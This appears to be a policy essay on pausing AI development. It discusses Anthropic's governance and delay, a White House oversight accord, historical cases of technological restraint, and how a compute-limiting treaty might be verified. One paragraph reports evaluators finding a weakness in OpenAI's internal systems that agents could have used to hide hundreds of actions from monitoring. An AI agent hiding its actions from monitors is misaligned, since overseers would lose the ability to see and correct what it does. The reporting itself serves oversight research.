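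Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to go faster by voting. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, which is supposed to keep the company from focusing only on profit, elects most of the board. Ordinary shares carry the other 49.9% of the votes, and the founders own some of those shares too. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) therefore overstates the case only slightly when it objects that public investors have no voice and must trust the founders to do the right thing. This arrangement helps careful managers resist impatient investors, but it would also let reckless managers ignore investors who are worried.

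Investors can still apply pressure in other ways. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first, analysts might consider Anthropic too slow, even if waiting had been the right decision. A lower share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in shares. It would also reduce the value of the founders' stakes. Amodei's was worth about $26 billion at the end of November, before the cost of exercising any options.

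Computing contracts may matter more than shareholders. The *Wall Street Journal*, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. A long pause would threaten the enormous revenue it needs to pay for them. A six-week delay would be much easier to bear, since Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Its revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing by the company's own standards.

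The market's first response is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei's essay appeared. But Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. A better test of investors' views would come if a rival took a clear lead while Anthropic was waiting.

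In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety". Going public does at least force a company to put such risks in writing.

### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describe its four layers of oversight: each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor checks again, and a board committee oversees compliance. The White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

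The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

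None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. They might prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and auditors could give rivals some assurance about one another's precautions. But the companies hire the auditors, and a company that failed an audit would face no legal penalty under the Accord.

Safety measures can even encourage racing. Suppose better controls halved every chance of catastrophe in the payoff example, to 10%, 6% and 1%. The thresholds for *L* would double, to 60 and 75. Two companies with an *L* of 50 would then race, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, when previously they would have held back, with a 2% risk. At an *L* of 20 they would race either way, and the controls would halve the risk. Since real companies mostly race already, better controls probably help, but they don't replace limits on speed.

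### Can anyone check a pause?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the six-week delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining and won't see the work begin, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and was moving its chips to later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose the pause if it were a cover for racing ahead.

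On 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus. This is better evidence because investors can sue over a materially false statement in such a filing, which is why even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something.

The filing is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motive. Anthropic told investors that it wanted to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, while Amodei's essay also mentioned alignment. Better security makes the public safer, because a thief could misuse the weights. But it also protects the company's most valuable asset, so Anthropic might have wanted it even if it had no concern for anyone else.

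Embedded evaluators could check much more. Pretraining occupies a vast number of chips for weeks, so an evaluator who could see the company's computing schedule would know whether pretraining had begun. Anthropic's 14-day wait is harder to check because, as Tech Trenches points out, safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what qualifies as safety research. An evaluator would need to know which jobs used the model and what each was for.

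Evaluators have found problems but have not had complete access. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, but both companies still limit what evaluators can see to protect trade secrets, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

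In the 2013 model, teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are, which gives some support for keeping those secrets. That could justify Anthropic's decision to withhold evidence of what is speeding up its research, but it is a poor reason to withhold the dates of a pause or a log of the jobs that used a new model. An evaluator could confirm the dates and the log to rivals and the public without revealing how the next model works.

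## What happened when other technologies were restrained

AI companies have so far held back for weeks or months at a time. People who want a longer halt point to cases in which scientists or governments held back for years. Joy cited biological weapons, and the 2023 letter cited human cloning. Their opponents reply that nobody has ever given up a really useful technology. Both arguments depend on exactly what people gave up in each case and how much they wanted it.

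### Szilard and the secret of fission

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction could sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. He feared that Germany would build one, so he asked physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results out of the journals. They would continue their experiments and send the results privately to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark.

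He nearly succeeded. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!", but he agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr joined too, although he doubted fission could produce a devastating explosion.

Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused to join the pact to withhold results. He believed in open science, and he needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia University. Finally, an American science news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced his team's main result. The physicist Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account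 of 1945, instead blames a letter that an American journal printed before all the Americans had joined. In both accounts, Joliot thought the Americans had already published, and this false impression that they had cheated helped to end the agreement.

His team published its estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

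A second attempt worked. In 1940, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the sensitive ones privately and planned to publish them later with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit. The scheme was voluntary, and Smyth calls it very successful.

The secrecy may have hindered Germany. Fermi had found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and he reluctantly kept the figure to himself. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in an American journal in 1940, apparently without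 the Germans noticing. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project but that this may have mattered little, since Germany was far behind for other reasons.

None of this slowed work on the bomb in America. Szilard was also urging President Roosevelt to take nuclear weapons seriously, and physicists built a bomb while keeping their results from Germany. Withholding evidence about what is speeding up its research may likewise slow Anthropic's rivals, but it does not slow Anthropic's own work.

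### Seven months without certain experiments

By 1974 biologists could join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues persuaded him to wait. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international conference had assessed the hazards. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

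Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, from the US National Library of Medicine, describes it as "universally observed". About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. They also agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous kinds. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in 1976. It began to relax them two years later, as the feared accidents had not happened.

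The moratorium was easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and everyone expected the pause to end soon. It also cost them little money. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) shows that entrepreneurs were already interested in the experiment that most alarmed scientists. But the moratorium didn't stop Stanford from applying for a patent on the technique in November 1974, and Genentech, the first big company in the field, started in 1976.

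In September 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasted Asilomar with the "gold rush" in AI and argued that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The AI companies' own pauses that year show that this claim is about right. Those pauses also resemble Asilomar in length and purpose. Berg and his colleagues wanted to find out how to do the research safely, and they never proposed giving it up. The research continued, and by 1982 people with diabetes could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

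### Cutting off the money

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. Supporters of such gain-of-function research said it would help people recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic. In January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily paused this work for a year.

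In 2014, American government laboratories had several accidents with anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The policy halted 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten of them. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a review procedure. By early 2019, officials had approved new experiments by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

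Researchers complied because the government funded them, so the pause did not bind anyone with private or foreign money. Officials also had to decide which experiments it covered. In 2016 NIH concluded that it did not cover certain work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan that NIH was helping to fund, and critics still dispute that decision. In May 2025, eleven years after the first pause, President Trump ordered a new stop to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

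A pause in government funding would have little effect on AGI research, because private investors pay for nearly all of it. But a ban on AGI could lead to disputes like the one over Wuhan, since somebody would have to decide whether each training run was covered.

### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

From 2012, a cheap method of editing DNA called CRISPR made it much easier to change an embryo's genes in a way that the child would pass on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed, but they accepted laboratory research on embryos. Many countries, including China, already had laws or guidelines against such pregnancies.

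In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and none had warned the public. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made the practice a crime.

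In March 2019, Berg and 17 other scientists proposed a worldwide moratorium, initially for perhaps five years, on starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. Governments did not agree on one, but national rules achieved much of the same effect. A survey published in 2020 found that about 75 countries prohibited such pregnancies and none expressly allowed them. No further births from edited embryos had been confirmed by the end of 2025.

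So the norm did not prevent the first edited babies, but it remained in place afterwards. It has faced little commercial pressure, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by testing their embryos. That pressure may be growing. At least two American start-ups raised money in 2025 to work on editing embryos, though they said they would establish safety first.

Scientists acted much earlier on mirror life. Proteins and DNA are built from molecules that could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and every known organism uses the same form of each. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium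 could spread unchecked and kill on a vast scale. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to support the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had worked towards a mirror cell and had given up that goal.

They estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had the chance to break the agreement. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to set the limits, and a UNESCO advisory committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The hardest disagreements concern work that stops short of a living cell. Chemists want mirror-image proteins as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make those drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a big step towards a mirror bacterium.

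### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a plan for an international authority to control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium onwards. Officials and scientists had drafted the plan under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations, added punishments that no country could veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would destroy its stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

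Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb first and consider how to enforce the ban afterwards. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

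No country gave anything up. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. One was that the authority would begin by surveying Soviet uranium, so the Americans could have learned what they wanted to know and then withdrawn. Another was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union's other military secrets.

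American support was also weaker than it looked. Many officials saw the bomb as their best defence against the Soviet army in Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, later compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

Better diplomacy would probably not have changed Stalin's mind. He had begun a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but the historian David Holloway doubts that this meant he wanted an agreement (*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Wilson Center). Holloway quotes Gromyko, who concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

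More modest measures did better. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) compares the plan with proposals for AI. It points to the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, and suggests that partial enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. South Korea and Taiwan dropped secret programmes under American pressure, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s.

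This is impressive restraint over an enormously valuable weapon. But South Korea and Taiwan could rely on American support for their defence, and the big powers kept their own arsenals. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, also cites the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped some American and Soviet missiles. These agreements show that bitter rivals can cooperate, though they are a precedent for slowing a technology's development rather than giving it up.

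### A treaty that failed to stop cheating, and one that caught it

Joy's favourite precedent began in November 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon's reasons were largely practical. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States could deter its enemies with nuclear weapons. It also did not want to encourage a weapon that poorer countries could afford. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Nearly every state has joined, but the convention has no inspectors.

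The Soviet Union also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to end the American programme, found their explanation plausible in the 1980s, but later led the investigation that disproved it. Western governments grasped the size of the Soviet programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

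The United States kept to its renunciation because it lost little by giving up the weapons. The Soviet government valued them more and could hide them, so for 17 years it violated a treaty it had helped to write.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did much better. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Chemists had warned about CFCs in 1974, and the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing them in 1978. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments first agreed to halve CFC production and then, as the evidence grew stronger, to end it by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poor ones. Every country has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered.

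Members of the Montreal Protocol limited trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poor ones pay for the switch away from CFCs. The biggest producer, DuPont, had opposed strict rules for years. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. DuPont had largely stopped looking for replacements around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and started again when regulation seemed likely. The pressure for a treaty therefore helped produce the substitutes that made the treaty affordable.

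Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. Discovering the violation took years, but it didn't require a defector.

### Where AGI research fits

The table compares the conditions in each case when people decided whether to hold back.

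| Case | Military value | Profit forgone | Substitutes | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Agreement about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing fission results, 1939 | Potentially decisive, but widely doubted | Little | None | A few laboratories | Easy: journals are public | Low |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Low | Little, for a few months | Other experiments | Few laboratories | Hard, but everyone knew everyone | Moderate |
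| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Low | Almost none | Partial: safer experiments | Dozens of laboratories | Easy for government grants, hard elsewhere | Low |
| Heritable genome editing | None | Small so far | Embryo testing, for most couples | Many laboratories and clinics | Hard before a birth | High about present safety |
| Mirror life | Low: impossible to control | Small | Mirror molecules made by chemists | None yet | Untested | High, with some dissent |
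| Atomic bombs, 1946 | Very high | Little | None | One, with others close behind | Hard in a closed country | High about the bomb, low about the remedy |
| Biological weapons, 1969–75 | Doubtful for nuclear powers | Almost none | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Many states | Very hard | High |
| CFCs, 1987 | None | Modest | Available within years | A few dozen companies | Fairly easy, from air samples | High soon afterwards |
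| **AGI research** | Very high | Very large | Narrow AI, for some uses | A few companies, probably more later | Easier for large training runs than for new methods | Low |

AGI research looks worst on profit and military value, and almost every entry in its row is open to dispute.

**Military value.** Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can retaliate, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that superintelligence is worthless as a weapon because it would kill its owner too. If governments came to believe that, their armies would have little reason to want superintelligence, as with biological weapons and mirror bacteria. AGI that stayed under control would be far more attractive to them.

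The companies already earn enormous revenues from AI and expect more from AGI. Grace's objection that an AI is worth nothing to owners it kills applies here too, but investors don't seem to expect AGI to kill them.

Aguirre thinks narrow AI could substitute for AGI and provide most of its benefits, but nobody has shown that it could. DuPont's experience suggests companies would look harder for alternatives if they expected a ban.

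Only a few companies can now train a frontier model, which makes AI easier to restrain than biological weapons in that respect. This may change if training keeps getting cheaper.

**Detection.** Data centres are large and use a lot of power, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says one training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons were.

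**Agreement about the harm.** The bombing of Hiroshima and the ozone hole gave governments visible evidence of harm. Researchers disagree about whether AGI would be catastrophic, and the Hugging Face break-in did little damage. But complete agreement isn't essential, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica.

### Has anyone given up something useful?

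Some useful technologies have been given up. CFCs were phased out even though they worked very well in refrigerators and were safer to handle than the gases they had replaced. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and shut its last reactors within a few years, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023.

AI Impacts has looked for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or for ethical reasons. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three of these cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what was at stake.

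- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Countries that restricted it have lost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives, partly because they burned dirtier fuels instead.
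- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The estimated cost of not doing so is $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

Even if these estimates are several times too high, the sums are far larger than the profits anybody gave up at Asilomar. Restraint can also work without a treaty. An ethics committee gets blamed for approving a fatal trial but seldom for blocking a life-saving one, so it has a strong incentive to refuse. Limits on use can slow a technology's development too, because engineers who build few reactors don't learn to build them cheaply.

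AI Impacts is unsure how much this proves, mainly because the benefits were spread so widely that nobody may have been really tempted to go ahead. If a vaccine had arrived a month earlier, the public would have gained far more than Pfizer. But OpenAI or Anthropic could expect to keep a large share of the profits from AGI.

The cases better support a narrower claim, that no technology has been given up everywhere and for good if it had great military or commercial value to the people who controlled it and no good substitute. Some countries have held back from nuclear weapons, but nine others have kept them. The world gave up CFCs after the chemical industry had substitutes to sell. Heritable genome editing might be a counterexample if it became valuable and people still refused it.

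### The trouble with lists of precedents

AI Impacts set out to collect examples of technological restraint, so its collection was bound to show that restraint is possible. This is a reasonable way to learn how people resist temptation, but it can't show how often they do. That would require a list of tempting and dangerous technologies chosen without knowing what became of them. The list would have to include failed attempts at restraint, such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated.

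The opposite bias is at least as strong. Successful restraint is easy to overlook because a technology that people never developed leaves no products and attracts few historians. People may also decide afterwards that anything abandoned can't have been very useful, and that reasoning dismisses every example of a useful technology being given up.

Timing also matters. Several of the best-known agreements were made between 1963 and 1975, when the United States and the Soviet Union were unusually willing to negotiate. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that the Baruch Plan is only one observation, and that a single shock might have changed how it ended. They therefore recommend studying how the people involved made their decisions, as well as counting successes and failures. On that approach, the most useful findings are fairly specific: Joliot thought others had already published, Stalin wanted his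 own bomb, and DuPont could sell a replacement.

### Delay and lasting abstention

Supporters of pausing AI and supporters of giving up AGI often cite the same examples of technological restraint, but most of those restraints ended. The recombinant-DNA moratorium lasted about seven months and the gain-of-function pause just over three years. The taboo on geoengineering research weakened in 2006, when the editor of a leading climate journal broke it. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold after two years, although experiments remain blocked. Italy's government is now trying to bring back nuclear power.

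Long records of restraint are also less reassuring than they seem. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody is known to have cloned a person in the nearly 30 years since. The arithmetic for rare faults in tests applies here too, with years in place of test runs. A restraint with a 9.5% chance of being broken each year would still have a 5% chance of lasting 30 years, so 30 years without a breach only make yearly risks above about 10% unlikely. The table shows how much the remaining uncertainty matters.

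| Yearly chance of a break | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | Less than 0.1% |

The chance would change over time. It could fall as people got used to a ban, as has probably happened with human cloning. For AGI it would more likely rise, because training would become cheaper and more countries could afford it.

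A single violation also matters much more for some technologies than for others. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children, and afterwards China jailed him and other governments could reaffirm their rules. The Montreal Protocol survived years of illegal emissions. AI Impacts points out that most past dangers grew with the amount of technology in use, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. If a single superintelligence could cause a worldwide catastrophe, a ban that worked as well as any of these might not be enough. It would have to prevent every violation, and no treaty or scientific norm has ever done that for long when what it banned was valuable.

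But this argument is about whether a ban would last permanently. A ban that lasted 20 years before someone broke it would be much better than no ban, if safety researchers used the time well. The precedents for delaying a technology are much stronger than those for giving one up, and Amodei, or anyone who wants a pause, only needs to defend a delay.

### Acting before the investment

The precedents show that the prediction "somebody will build it anyway" has often been wrong, and they suggest when it is most likely to be wrong, but they don't show that AGI could be given up.

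Scientists found it easiest to hold back before anybody had much to lose. Mirror bacteria don't exist, so no company depends on them, and recombinant DNA had no products in 1974. AI Impacts thinks norms worked against geoengineering partly because the research was at an early stage, and doubts that they would work as well in AI, where many people have already invested their careers. Companies have also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to chips and data centres.

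That is a serious obstacle to giving up AGI, which OpenAI's president says his company has already reached. Superintelligence is a better candidate for restraint because nobody is selling it yet. The 2025 statement on superintelligence and the appeal over mirror life both ask people not to build something until there is good evidence that it would be safe. But superintelligence is closer to ordinary business than mirror life is. A chemist can make a mirror-image drug without taking most of the steps towards a mirror bacterium, while an AI company that improves its best commercial model may be taking the next step towards superintelligence, and its investors expect it to keep going.

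## Could a worldwide halt be verified and enforced?

The Montreal Protocol survived years of cheating partly because scientists could measure the banned gases in the air. AI research leaves no such trace, since a new training method fits on a memory stick and researchers can work on ideas anywhere. Most proposals for a worldwide halt therefore focus on compute, the computing power that developers need to turn ideas into powerful models.

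### Why proposals count chips

AI chips come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. These machines would be hard to smuggle. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, they ship in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

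Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide when in use. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, draws 700 watts. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, so it has large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A group of only 16 needs about 11 kilowatts, as much as some home chargers for electric cars.

A ban on the biggest training runs is therefore much easier to check than a ban on all AGI research. That may change, because China is building its own chip industry and researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips.

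### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has produced the most detailed plan. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles, with comments on each. The treaty would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

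The central rules limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, that developers may use in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval, continuous monitoring, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

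The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and below the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that limits on ability would be better in principle, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. MIRI also admits that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so any limit is risky.

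To enforce these limits, governments would first find the chips. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared building. Governments would give a new technical body a register of these chips, update it every 90 days, and get permission before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

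They would then check what the chips were doing. A developer planning a run between the two main limits would submit its code and data, and could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site had both approved in writing. If inspectors couldn't tell whether a data centre was obeying the rules, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would supervise the technical body. A country that suspected cheating could ask for a surprise inspection, and the accused country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But the council would have to approve each one unanimously, so either superpower could block an inspection of its own territory. That veto is a serious gap in a treaty meant mainly to reassure these two governments about each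 other, although using it would look suspicious and both countries would still have spies and satellites.

### Could inspectors find the chips?

The answer depends mostly on the size of the group. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about how fast an H100 can train a model. The 10^26 column extends their calculation to a training run a hundred times the treaty's limit.

| H100s | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | When authorities should have found it | Use of satellites |
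|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 | None |

In every row except the first, authorities are supposed to find each group of chips at about the time it could complete a banned run, or slightly before. This search order is sensible, but Scher and colleagues say it may become quite difficult to find groups of fewer than 100 chips, and MIRI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably monitor groups of 16.

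The available methods differ in what they can detect and how soon governments could use them:

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and registers | Who bought chips, even in small numbers | Sellers already have records | Smuggled and resold chips |
| Satellites and power data | Sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Available now | Can't show what the chips are doing |
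| Inspectors, gates and cameras | Chips that somebody adds, removes or alters | Under two years | Access to military and commercial secrets |
| Devices built into chips | How owners use chips, from a distance | Two to five years, for versions that resist governments | Existing chips need refitting |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and banned research | Needs new legal protection | Fear of punishment |

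The estimate for gates and cameras comes from a 2025 technical review, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which notes that security cameras are already standard in data centres. The main change would be to let foreign inspectors share them or install their own. The estimate for built-in devices dates from 2024. Scher and colleagues adopted it because they knew of no significant progress since. Less secure versions of the devices might take only months.

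Sales records miss a large number of smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If these chips are spread among many small buyers, they matter much less than if a government has collected 100,000 in one place. Foreign inspectors would need to find out which is the case, and they couldn't do that from sales records alone.

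### Checking what the chips are doing

After finding a data centre, inspectors still have to determine whether it is training a new model or running an existing one (inference). Training a large model requires many chips to exchange results constantly, whereas answering a customer takes only a few chips. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between groups of chips, so that the data centre could serve customers but not train a large model efficiently. They could also ask the owner what each job was and rerun some to check whether the results matched.

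The distinction between training and inference is less clear than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does in ordinary use.

The technology is also immature. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in *Time* in August, described the engineers working on it as a small group. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) is a December survey by a LessWrong user who warned that he was not an expert. He concluded that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. Governments could therefore verify a halt much sooner if they accepted losing the use of existing AI for a few years, but MIRI wants to avoid that loss,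 and it would make a treaty far less popular.

Some researchers are working on the easier problem of checking how a cooperating company divides its compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for improving AI, for safety research and for serving customers, and that outside auditors check these reports. He argues that nearly every way of slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, depends on this, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. His colleagues Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think a basic audit of this kind is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

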